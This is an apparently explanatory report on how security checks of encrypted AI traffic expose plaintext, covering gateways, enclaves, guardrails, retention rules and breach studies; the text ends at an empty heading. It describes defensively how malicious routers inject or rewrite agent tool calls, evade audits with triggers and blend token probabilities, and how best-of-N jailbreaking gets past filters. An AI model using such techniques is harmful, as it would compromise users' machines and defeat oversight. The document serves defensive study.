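# Security inspection of encrypted AI requests and the plaintext it exposes

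## What the security checks read and where a request is readable

Most people and companies use large AI models over a network. An application on a laptop or company server sends a request to a provider's data centre, which returns a response. The request holds the user's question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation. When the model works as an agent, the response may contain a tool call, which is an instruction for other software to do something such as search a folder, run a command or send an email. Encryption protects this traffic from outsiders on the network. Organisations also want security checks on it because a model can leak confidential material, follow instructions an attacker planted in a document, or do something its user never asked for.

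A request in readable form is plaintext, and its encrypted form is ciphertext. Encryption conflicts with security checks because it limits how many parties hold the plaintext, which a check normally needs to judge the request.

### The path of a request

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma et al., 2026) describes an office agent that may read a firm's internal pricing materials. The user has told it to send only the public version of a quotation to one customer. Suppose the user is a sales employee and the agent connects to its model the way many company agents do.

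The employee's instruction leaves the application encrypted under TLS (transport layer security), which also protects ordinary web browsing. It arrives at a gateway, a service between the application and the model providers that checks who is calling, picks a provider account, forwards the request and records its cost. The TLS session ends at the gateway, where the request becomes readable; this is called TLS termination. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gateway, or "router" in the paper, then opens a separate TLS session to the provider, so the whole exchange exists as plaintext inside the gateway: prompts, tool definitions, tool outputs, the tool calls the model proposes and any passwords or keys in the traffic. Every proxy of this type works this way, so the exposure does not require a break-in.

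Like the gateway, the provider decrypts the request, because running a model means doing arithmetic on its inputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) treats full access to the inputs and outputs as a requirement of that computation. The model's first response is probably a tool call to open a price file. The call travels back through the gateway, and the application opens the file and includes its contents in the next request. By the time the agent proposes an email, the gateway and the provider have both held the internal prices in plaintext, even if the email is harmless.

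| Place | State of the data | Who can read it there |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's application | Plaintext | The employee and whoever administers the device |
| Network to the gateway | Ciphertext | Nobody in between |
| Gateway | Plaintext | The gateway's operator |
| Network to the provider | Ciphertext | Nobody in between |
| Provider's servers and the model | Plaintext | The provider and possibly its cloud host |
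| Return trip with the tool call | Ciphertext on the network, plaintext at the gateway | The gateway's operator, then the application |
| Mail service that carries out the call | Plaintext of the address, text and attachments | The mail service and the recipient |

"Operator" here means the party that runs the machines a request passes through, together with its staff.

### Encryption in transit, at rest and in use

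TLS protects data in transit, and disk encryption protects data at rest, such as stored files and logs. Neither protects data in use, which is text held in memory while a processor works on it. Biderman, Narayan and Ré write in *Mind the Trust Gap* that, as a result, chat messages are usually in plain text in the cloud, where someone could inspect or store them.

Confidential computing is an attempt to close that gap with hardware. Its basic unit is the enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory is designed to be unreadable by the host machine, even through its operating system. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine scrambles data on its way into memory and unscrambles it only when the processor needs it.

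A remote user can't tell from isolation alone which program is running inside the enclave. The platform therefore computes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, called a remote attestation. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value before sending anything. The enclave can also include its own encryption key in the signed statement, so that the user can encrypt a request that only that enclave can decrypt.

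Attestation proves which code is running, as Xie and colleagues stress, but not whether that code is trustworthy. An enclave whose program copied every prompt to a public log would still produce a valid attestation. The measurement is informative only if someone has audited the source code and can show that the source produces that measurement. The trusted code is all the code that must be correct for the confidentiality guarantee to hold, including the user's own verification software and the program in the enclave.

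Where the encryption ends matters as much as the enclave does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate two designs. In one, the service provider decrypts the request and passes it into the enclave, by which time the provider has already had the plaintext. In the other, the client encrypts the request so that it opens only inside. The second design gives a protected boundary, the set of places where plaintext may exist: here the user's device and the attested enclave. The plaintext has not gone away, since the model in the enclave still works on readable text. (Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on ciphertext, would avoid even that, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at scale in June 2025.)

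A security check placed anywhere outside that boundary needs the plaintext brought out to it. How much plaintext depends on the check.

### Injection, sensitive data and policy

A guardrail is a classifier or set of rules that checks a model's inputs, outputs or tool calls and returns a verdict, such as allow, block or a risk category. Guardrails mostly do four jobs on agent traffic, and how much they read varies a good deal by job.

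Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In the quotation case, it might be a line in the customer's last email telling the agent to attach the internal cost sheet. A check can look for such text one document at a time. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code has a probe that scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach the agent, and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack it. Other injection checks must also read the user's request. The one in OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* compares each tool call and each tool result with the user's goal, so it raises an alarm if the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire money to an unknown recipient.

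A sensitive-data check, often sold as data loss prevention, scans for secrets, personal data or confidential material about to leave an organisation. Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)* describes a scan at an AI gateway that covers the full text of requests and responses, including tool arguments and results where these appear in the message. When a provider streams its answer word by word, the gateway holds the answer back until it is complete and then scans it. The scan has to read nearly all of the text, because a card number or an unreleased price can appear anywhere in it. It does not need to know the conversation's purpose or who made the request, because it matches patterns in the text.

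Policy evaluation means deciding whether a request is allowed under an organisation's or a provider's rules. It can require less of the request's content than any other check. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule that permits a refund only if the user is "John" and the amount is under $500. To apply it, the gateway needs only the user's identity, the name of the tool and the refund amount. AWS restricts the context for such rules to the tool's input parameters, which excludes the rest of the conversation. But many policies depend on what a text means, which is not recorded in any field. For those, developers use models such as the one in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which has to read the messages themselves, along with a written policy, to reason about whether they comply.

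### Why tool intent needs the task, the call and the history

The hardest of the four is the tool-intent judgement, which decides whether an agent's proposed tool call matches what the user authorised. Ordinary access control does not settle this, because the office agent has a valid mail account and permission to open both price lists, whichever one it attaches. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that agents also require checking whose authority a call exercises, for what task, and through which chain of delegation.

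To judge the quotation email, a checker must see:

- the employee's instruction, which names the customer and limits the agent to the public version;
- every recipient in the final call, including copies and blind copies;
- the final text and attachments;
- the earlier steps that show where this content came from, above all which price file the agent took it from.

The checker needs all of these to judge the request. The tool name is "send email" whether the message is proper or disastrous. The arguments add an address and, for example, a price of €14,200, but they don't show whether the address belongs to the right customer or whether the price is public or the firm's internal minimum. The instruction adds the rule that internal prices must stay inside the firm, but only the history shows which kind of price this is. The history is also insufficient without the final call, because the agent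 was allowed to read both files and any breach would be in what it put in the message.

Products in use already collect all this. Microsoft publishes an example for Copilot Studio, its tool for building company agents, in which the agent asks an outside threat-detection service for approval before each tool call. A user asks for an email to "the customer" and, when prompted, names John Doe. The agent looks up Doe's address with one tool call, then proposes an email to that address with a blind copy to hacker@evil.com, and the service blocks it. That address is obviously suspicious, but an attacker could register a domain resembling the customer's. The checker would then have to compare the blind copy with the conversation and the looked-up address, all of which the agent sends along.

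Research systems differ mainly in how they represent the interaction history. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) reads the history along with the user's request and the candidate action. *ToolFence* (2026) compresses the history into a label on each argument, which records whether the value came from the user, a named tool or the model itself, and can include a list of recent tool calls. These labels expose less text. They would show that the €14,200 came from a file-reading tool, but perhaps not which file it came from, and the quotation case depends on which file it was.

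Luo and colleagues trained a classifier on tool names alone and tested it on 1,252 calls from public agent benchmarks. It reached an F1 score of 0.846 (F1 combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect). The score mostly reflects that some tools in those benchmarks appear far more often in unsafe calls than in safe ones, so it is weak evidence against the argument above. The researchers then built 80 sets of cases in which only the authorisation changed, while the proposed call and the history stayed fixed, so that the same call was safe in one version and unsafe in the other. A check that reads only the call must give both versions the same answer, so it gets one wrong. None of the seven methods tested got every case right in even one of the 80 sets, including those that read the user's task. A check therefore needs to read the task,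 but these fairly small classifiers did not make good use of it.

Anthropic's own system is the best counterexample to the claim that one checker needs everything at once. Before a risky action runs in Claude Code, a classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool outputs because hostile text enters through them, and removes the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments cannot lead to a bad approval. Its engineers also tried a version that read only tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic acknowledges a limitation of the version they kept. If the user never mentioned a particular value, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. That may be tolerable for a coding agent, but it would not be for the quotation, where the decision depends on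 where the price came from. The design also does not reduce what the system as a whole reads, because the separate injection probe scans the tool outputs.

Developers are under pressure to give security classifiers more context over time. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of a set of 52 real actions that had overstepped the user's wishes. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent, for instance by taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared code history. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a later round of hardening against synthetic attacks cut the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. The main change was to give the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private, because sending code to a private repository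 can be routine, while sending it to a public one can be a leak.

### Whom a check protects

Security checks can protect the user or protect others from the user. Microsoft distinguishes the two in Prompt Shields, a filter for models on its Foundry platform. In a document attack, a third party hides instructions in an email or web page, and the user is the victim. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to get the model to break its rules. Much of the industry calls both prompt injection.

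Provider checks for dangerous misuse belong to the second type. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* describes a check that evaluates each part of a model's output together with the conversation that led to it, because some outputs look harmless alone. It reads about as much as a tool-intent check does, and it is meant to protect people outside the conversation.

A sensitive-data check can work for or against the user. If an employee's agent attaches the internal price list by mistake, the firm's scan saves the employee from an embarrassing error. The same scan works against an employee who has decided to sell the list to a competitor. A tool-intent check would not catch the sale, because it checks whether the agent's call matches the user's instruction, and the user told the agent to send the list.

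Whether a check is meant to protect users or restrain them affects where it can run. A check that protects users can run on their own device and report only to them, because they have every reason to run it honestly. Users whom a check is meant to restrain may switch it off, feed it altered text, or use its verdicts to find a wording that gets through. An employer or provider imposing such a check will therefore want some assurance that it ran, and possibly a report of what it found.

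### The reader that a check adds

Luo and colleagues call the extra visibility that an outside check creates "audit-induced privacy exposure". The check exposes the request to a new reader if the party running it would otherwise have held only ciphertext or nothing. If that party already had the plaintext, the check adds no new reader, but it may still create new logs and new uses for the data.

Cloudflare's *Data loss prevention* says that the company's general filter for corporate web traffic must decrypt TLS before it can scan the body of a secure web request. Cloudflare's AI gateway doesn't need this step because the application sends its requests to the gateway, where they are already readable. Turning on scanning therefore exposes traffic that the web filter would otherwise have passed through encrypted, while in the AI gateway it exposes nothing further, but only because the customer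 already let the gateway read its requests by adopting it.

A new reader may also receive more data than its check uses. Microsoft lists what a Copilot Studio agent shares with an outside threat-detection provider before each tool call: the recent prompt and chat history, earlier tool outputs, the user's identity, and the proposed call with the agent's reasons for it. Microsoft warns that the provider may process and store this data under different policies, possibly in another region. The security company CrowdStrike is one such provider. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the service analyses only the tool name and input parameters, but the service also receives the rest and logs the latest user message, the conversation history and the tool inputs. A firm that connected the quotation agent to this service would share the conversation about prices even though the check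 does not analyse it.

Every content check therefore needs someone or something that can process the content. Who or what should do this is an open question. It could be an operator's staff and software under access rules, an attested program in an enclave, a server that computes on ciphertext it cannot decrypt, or the user's own device.

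## How an outside inspector exposes the plaintext that encryption protected

The gateway between the sales employee and the model provider decrypts every request from one TLS connection and holds it in plaintext before encrypting it again for a second connection to the provider. Nothing looks wrong to the employee. The application checks the gateway's certificate, which is genuine, but this check doesn't show what the gateway does with the plaintext.

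Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, point out that clients hand a gateway in this position readable requests as part of the service, so it has no encryption to defeat. They report that the packaged version of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source gateway, has more than 240 million downloads, and that OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. Some providers pass requests on to another company, and each company in the chain decrypts the request and encrypts it again.

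### Corporate web filters did this first

Employers decrypted their staff's web traffic well before AI gateways existed. To inspect HTTPS (web traffic protected by TLS), a company installs its own root certificate on staff computers. Its proxy can then issue itself a certificate for any website, such as a bank's, and the browser accepts it. The proxy has one encrypted session with the browser and another with the website, and it reads the plaintext between them, as an AI gateway does.

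*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017), by Zakir Durumeric and co-authors, measured how often HTTPS connections are intercepted. Each browser opens a TLS connection in a characteristic way, so the researchers looked for connections whose opening message did not match the browser named in the request. They found interception on roughly 4% to 11% of connections, depending on where they measured, and many of the intercepting products left the connection less secure than the browser would have. The US National Security Agency's 2019 guidance, *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*, treated inspection as legitimate but warned that the inspecting device becomes an attractive target and that its administrators could misuse what they see. The agency advised organisations to decrypt traffic at only one point inside their networks.

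Both warnings apply to AI gateways, and an agent's requests would probably give an attacker more information than most web pages. A model usually keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the agent resends the conversation and the files it has read.

### Where copies of a request can arise

Decryption creates a plaintext copy of the request in the gateway's memory. A service that only forwarded traffic could discard that copy within seconds. Inspection and troubleshooting tend to create more copies, and different people can access each one.

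| Place | What it may hold | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway memory | The whole request and response while the gateway handles them | The gateway's administrators, possibly its cloud host, and anyone who breaks into the machine or changes its software |
| Request logs | Full messages, or extracts such as web addresses, for as long as the operator keeps them | Operations and support staff, and any company that stores the logs |
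| Traces, the step-by-step records that developers use to debug an agent | Each model call and tool result in order | Developers, and any company that supplies the tracing tool |
| A second vendor's classifier | The prompt, history and proposed tool call that the gateway or agent sends for a verdict | The vendor's staff and its own suppliers |
| Alert queue | Flagged messages with enough surrounding text to judge them | Security analysts, outside reviewers and sometimes the authorities |

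The copy in memory is the hardest to avoid, and even an honest operator can lose control of it. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the public site where developers get Python software, and stole credentials and wallets. Even a firm that ran its own gateway and trusted all its staff could have installed one of these versions in a routine update.

The remaining copies depend on how the operator runs the service, and many are made for security checks. An analyst can't tell whether an alarm was false without reading the text that set it off. In a notice marked 27 October 2026, OpenRouter said that it would check every request for child sexual abuse material as it passes through, including requests under zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses after serving them. OpenRouter may keep flagged content for human review and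 reporting, so a false alarm could put an innocent customer's message in front of reviewers. OpenRouter also uses a model to categorize a small number of sampled prompts, and it uses the categories for reporting and for ranking models. It stores the categories anonymously unless the customer has agreed to wider use.

### Blocking a request does not undo the disclosure

Suppose the office agent drafts its email to a customer with the internal price list attached, and an outside checking service blocks it. The customer never sees the list, but the checking service has already read it. Luo and colleagues note that audit-induced privacy exposure, the extra visibility an outside check creates, occurs even if the auditor blocks the call.

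In their model, the auditor receives three things at each step, written (u, a, h): the user's instruction u, the proposed call a with its final arguments, and the history h of earlier calls and everything they returned. The exposure is the part of (u, a, h) that the auditor did not already know. The auditor needs all three before it can reach a verdict, so the verdict does not affect how much is exposed.

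Each check includes the history of the task, so the exposure grows as the task goes on. Suppose the agent opens the public price list, opens the internal one, looks up the customer's address and then proposes the email. A service that checks every call runs four checks, and by the fourth it has both price lists, even if the email quotes only public prices. Because the service checks every call, most of what it reads will come from people who did nothing wrong. If one call in a thousand is unsafe, the service also reads the other 999.

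That argument concerns only confidentiality, and a firm may still benefit overall from using an outside auditor. Luo and colleagues expect firms to want specialist auditors because they can draw on attacks they have seen at other clients. It is also much better for a vendor under contract to read the firm's internal prices than for the customer to read them during a negotiation.

### From reading to rewriting

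A checking service that receives only a copy of the request can read it, but can affect the agent only through its verdict. The outside threat-detection services for Copilot Studio work this way. A gateway in the path can also change what passes through it. In the quotation case, the model could propose a proper email and the gateway could then add a blind-copy recipient.

Xie and colleagues describe how this works against coding agents, which run commands on a developer's own machine. A malicious gateway can replace a shell command in the model's response with an equally well-formed one, and the client never sees the original. It can also change only the package name in an install command, so that the agent installs a malicious package with a nearly identical name. A defence that checks only which websites the agent contacts would miss this, because the malicious package comes from the usual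 site.

Fu and colleagues tested what agents do with such responses. They put a router of their own between the models and four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and prepared 400 malicious injections by hand. They delivered these in four ways:

- The crudest method threw away the model's response and sent a malicious tool call in its place.
- Another kept the response intact and appended the malicious call, so that the agent still did the work the developer expected.
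- A subtler version also rewrote the model's explanation to fit the malicious call.
- The most elaborate method regenerated the whole answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the router ran the model twice, once with the attacker's instructions and once without, and drew the next token from a mixture of the two sets of probabilities, with weight α on the first and 1 − α on the second.

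Without added defences, the agents' defence success rate was 0% under all four methods. The researchers then tried a list of permitted commands and a review of each response by a language model. Both helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack. Their shared weakness is that they treat the response as the provider's own work. Because the researchers controlled the router, the experiment measures how much damage a malicious router could do but does not estimate how many routers are malicious.

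### How often intermediaries misbehave

In *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Hanzhi Liu, Chaofan Shou and colleagues looked for real abuse among 428 commodity routers. They ran agent workflows that included tools and credentials through the routers, so that a dishonest operator would have something to alter or steal. Fu and colleagues give the study's main counts: 9 routers (about 2%) injected malicious tool calls, 2 used adaptive evasion, and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials in transit.

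These counts are probably too low for the routers in the sample. A router that uses adaptive evasion misbehaves only on some trigger, such as a particular tool name, a keyword or the number of requests so far. Xie and colleagues point out that an auditor with a finite set of test requests may see only good behaviour from such a router. Theft is also hard to count, because a tester can't detect it if the operator copies a credential and never uses it. On the other hand, 428 commodity routers are a poor guide to the gateways that large companies buy or run themselves, and the percentages count services regardless of how much traffic each one carries. As Fu and colleagues note, the study also tested only the routers, so it did not observe whether an agent acted on the altered response.

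Liu and colleagues also tried client-side defences, including rules for tool calls, screening for anomalies and a log of the responses received, but found ways around each. They concluded that a client which sees only the delivered responses can't protect the secrets in its requests. Xie and colleagues accept this and propose moving the forwarding code into an enclave.

A smaller study later in 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), had milder findings. The researchers tested 20 third-party gateways, which they call relays, that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary coding and setup questions and confirmed no injection. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later.

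The two studies are compatible, as Wu and colleagues note. They sent harmless, standalone requests that gave the relays no agent to hijack. They also chose relays with English websites, ordinary card or PayPal payment and a minimum deposit of $15 or less, which excluded services that take only cryptocurrency. However, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The relays may have added hidden text to the prompts or inflated the count, and a customer can't tell which.

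Wu and colleagues also point out that comparing responses can't show whether a relay keeps messages, because a relay can store every conversation and still return correct answers. Undetected storage is the more relevant risk with an inspector, since it is designed to read messages and reading them doesn't change the response.

### Planted secrets and the readers they revealed

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test designed to catch these silent readers. Researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company where HD Moore is chief research officer, seeded about two million prompts with canary tokens, which are planted secrets that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tied to an empty account. If someone later opened the link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt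 that person or program had read.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the test exposed breaches at three inference providers, the companies that run models for others. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the researchers sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request from those periods and tried some of the keys within hours.

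The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. A security check that immediately rejects bad requests would not have prevented this, because the requests had already arrived in readable form.

At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-data-retention setting. That setting limits what the provider stores, so it doesn't protect requests from a thief who copies live traffic.

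Sellers on one marketplace for AI services collected what customers sent without having to break in. They offered models at the lowest prices and switched on request logging. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of the planted keys reached the marketplace through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its customers' traffic there.

All these readers got their access by hosting models, forwarding requests or breaking into companies that did. They would have had it without any security check, so their cases are evidence of what happens to plaintext in general. In the case closest to inspection, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that Dragos tried on the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. This also happened when the researchers used American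 hosting companies that resell the lab's models, so the lab was reading prompts from those companies' customers, who may never have heard of it.

The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed data from users who opted out of storage. In a notice on 24 November, summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained that its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the addresses from those logs. It said it had recorded only web and IP addresses and, apart from the links being opened, had found no sign in the requests it checked that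 prompts or responses had reached third parties.

If that account is right, a security check copied requests whose senders had asked for no copies. MiniMax already had the plaintext, so the check didn't expose it to another company. But the check did create a log and visit private links. Those visits are serious when a link opens a document for anyone who has it. The explanation comes from MiniMax itself, though, and at least one business partner assumed the worst. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to the affected models as exposed.

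People can also see stored prompts. The Hacker News reports that someone posted a secret link from a prompt in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had revealed only its first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a saved copy of the prompt.

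OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes the company's response on 22 November. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. Each endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The company notified all potentially affected customers and said the findings did not show any breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting the planted-secret test to run continuously and checking network paths for providers that forward requests to third parties. Endpoints must pass validation before they regain the status.

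Continuous testing should be better than trusting a provider's stated retention policy, but it detects only readers who act on what they find. It would never detect an analyst who reads the quotation in an alert queue but doesn't open a link or try a password.

### When the inspector already has the plaintext

A security check exposes much less if the company running it already has access to the request in plaintext. A provider can run a classifier on the text it has decrypted for its model, using the same machines. If it then deletes both the model's copy and the classifier's copy, the check exposes almost nothing more of the customer's data.

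OpenAI's service for customers with zero data retention comes close to this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction on its own. OpenAI does not keep the prompts or responses, and says that customer content is not available to its staff for review. A firm that already trusts OpenAI to run the model takes on little extra risk by accepting the check. The risk is greater if the provider stores the text, because a thief or a curious employee then has longer to find it, even though the same company reads it. Anthropic stores text for 30 days for safety purposes when business users use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

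A check can add readers even within one company. Luo and colleagues draw boundaries between parties according to who can read the data and who holds the keys, so two departments of the same provider can count as separate parties. If the engineers who run the model never look at conversations and the provider creates a team to review flagged ones, that team's members are new readers.

A third party that exists only to check requests adds another organisation that could be breached, with its own staff, logs and suppliers. Suppose each company holding the plaintext has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, and that breaches are independent. With two companies, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. A third raises it to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The 2% is invented, and independence is doubtful, since one attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers in the Dragos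 study at the same time. The calculation also leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by staff.

An outside scanner harms confidentiality most when encryption would otherwise have kept outsiders from reading the request. In the ordinary arrangement, the scanner becomes the third company to read the quotation request. If the employee's device instead encrypts the request directly to an attested enclave, the scanner becomes its first outside reader, because it receives a readable copy that the enclave cannot protect.

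## The case for inspecting readable requests under access rules

One way to handle the exposure is to let an operator read requests under rules that limit which staff and programs may see the text, for what purpose and for how long. Much of medicine already works this way. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's arrangement for customers subject to HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs and doesn't require immediate deletion.

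Security teams, gateway makers and model providers defend this approach. Some of their arguments justify only a brief inspection of each request, while others depend on an operator storing the text for weeks.

### One inspection point for every model

A firm may use models from several providers, each with its own built-in safety features. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*, a Cloudflare post, argues that these features vary with each provider's philosophy, risk tolerance and legal obligations, so developers struggle to protect users equally well across models. A gateway can apply one set of rules to every model and log the results in one place.

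The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025) makes the case for inspection by corporate security teams. Scanning at the network level covers personal devices and unapproved AI tools, which scanners installed on company laptops miss. Many firms consider a ban instead, but the Alliance expects staff to respond by using AI tools in secret. It also argues that firms must stop sensitive data before it reaches a model, because they may never be able to remove it afterwards. This last argument is too broad, since running a model on a prompt doesn't store the prompt in the model. The danger comes from providers that log prompts or train on them.

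Liao describes how Cloudflare's guardrail handles a request:

1. The gateway receives the prompt in plaintext and passes it to Llama Guard 3 8B, a small classifier from Meta that runs on Cloudflare's own machines.
2. The classifier returns a verdict for each hazard category. For "Teach me how to steal company data without being detected", it marks the category for non-violent crimes as unsafe.
3. The gateway looks up what the customer has chosen for that category, which may be to ignore the problem, flag it or block the request. A blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the customer doesn't pay for a response.
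4. If the prompt passes, the gateway forwards it and puts the model's response through the same check before the user sees it.
5. The gateway logs the prompt, the response and the guardrail's decision, with an identifier that links each verdict to the request it judged.

Cloudflare later added a sensitive-data scan that runs at the same point in the path. Other gateways can also redact. In the version the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, the gateway replaces names, account numbers and access keys with placeholders before forwarding the prompt, so the original values never reach the model provider or its logs. The gateway restores the values in the response only if the user is authorised and gives a reason, and it records each restoration in a log that nobody can alter.

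Redaction works well for a card number but less well for the sales employee's quotation, because the internal price of €14,200 looks like any other price. A label on the file, such as "confidential", would help the gateway recognise it, but the Alliance concedes that AI software often cuts documents into chunks, and the label may no longer apply to a chunk on its own. The gateway still reads the original text, but redaction can keep sensitive details from reaching the provider and the logs, where plaintext survives longest.

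How long it survives depends on settings that many users will never look at. Anthropic's published periods for business customers differ enormously:

| What Anthropic holds | How long it keeps the text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests under zero data retention | Not stored once it has sent the response |
| Batches of requests that it processes later | 29 days |
| Requests to its most capable models | At least 30 days by default |
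| Conversations that its safety systems have flagged | Up to 2 years, even under zero data retention |
| Transcripts of sessions on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period or has zero data retention for those sessions |

The transcripts kept for six years are for the customer's own compliance staff, who can retrieve them through a special interface. A firm could therefore negotiate hard over its provider's 30-day retention period and overlook the copies kept much longer for its own auditors.

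### Why analysts want to see the text

Even a good automated check can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 90% of these with a false positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About eleven in twelve alerts are then wrong, and an operator that suspended accounts automatically would mostly punish innocent customers.

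Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a person who reviews a flag "still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives". To do this for the quotation email, the reviewer would need to see the price and the file it came from.

By the same arithmetic, reviewers have to open about 1,000 harmless conversations to find the 90 attackers. Anthropic may also keep flagged text for up to two years, so a request that triggers a false alarm may be stored far longer than one that triggers nothing.

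Stored attacks can also improve the detectors. Attackers try wordings that a developer wouldn't think to test, and a classifier trained on those wordings should recognise more of them. Anthropic says on a 2025 page for users of its consumer plans that it may use flagged conversations to train models for its safeguards team. But it promises business customers not to train models on retained data without their express permission. For those customers, improvements have to come mostly from staff studying attacks and adjusting the defences, which is slower.

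### Misuse that shows only across many requests

The arguments so far could justify storing flagged requests and deleting the rest. The case for also storing requests that look harmless is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request.

One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If a filter stops each variation with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N variations succeeds is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 95% for 300 variations. A filter that checks each request in isolation will therefore usually fail to stop this attack, whereas a system that compares requests would detect the hundreds of nearly identical prompts.

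A provider could catch a crude version of the attack without storing any text, by counting how many of each account's requests the filter has blocked. This is harder if the attacker spreads the variations over many accounts, and it fails if each step looks innocent, because the filter then blocks nothing. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios an example: someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from an administrator doing their job.

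In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites a real operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic documented in September. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic also says some of the misuse it has seen came from stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without a record of the real customer's normal behaviour.

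So some text, or something derived from it, has to be kept after the request ends. The examples do not show that the provider must keep it, or that people must be able to read it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic put this argument into practice on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is generally available and has additional safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic required conversations with either model to be stored for 30 days, even for businesses that had negotiated zero data retention.

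Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets rules for storing and reading prompts and outputs on every platform that offers these models, including the large clouds. Covered models are those whose capabilities Anthropic thinks call for extra safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the text. Only a small set of approved reviewers can get access, and only through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system has flagged the content. A log that the reviewers can't suppress or change records every access. Anthropic deletes the text automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

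Older models kept their existing retention terms and customers could refuse the new terms, so Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* slightly overstated the requirement when it told corporate buyers that it "overrides existing zero-retention agreements". A request to Fable 5 from a workspace without retention returns an error. Customers can turn retention on in one workspace and leave it off in the others, so the sales firm could write brochures with Fable 5 and quotations with an older model. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS documentation lists Fable 5 as unavailable until the account switches to a mode named "provider_data_share", although Anthropic says the retained data stays within AWS.

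The rule still applies to newer models. Anthropic added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 to its *Covered Models* list on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Since September, however, it has offered some customers a way to avoid the rule, following complaints over the summer.

### How customers reacted

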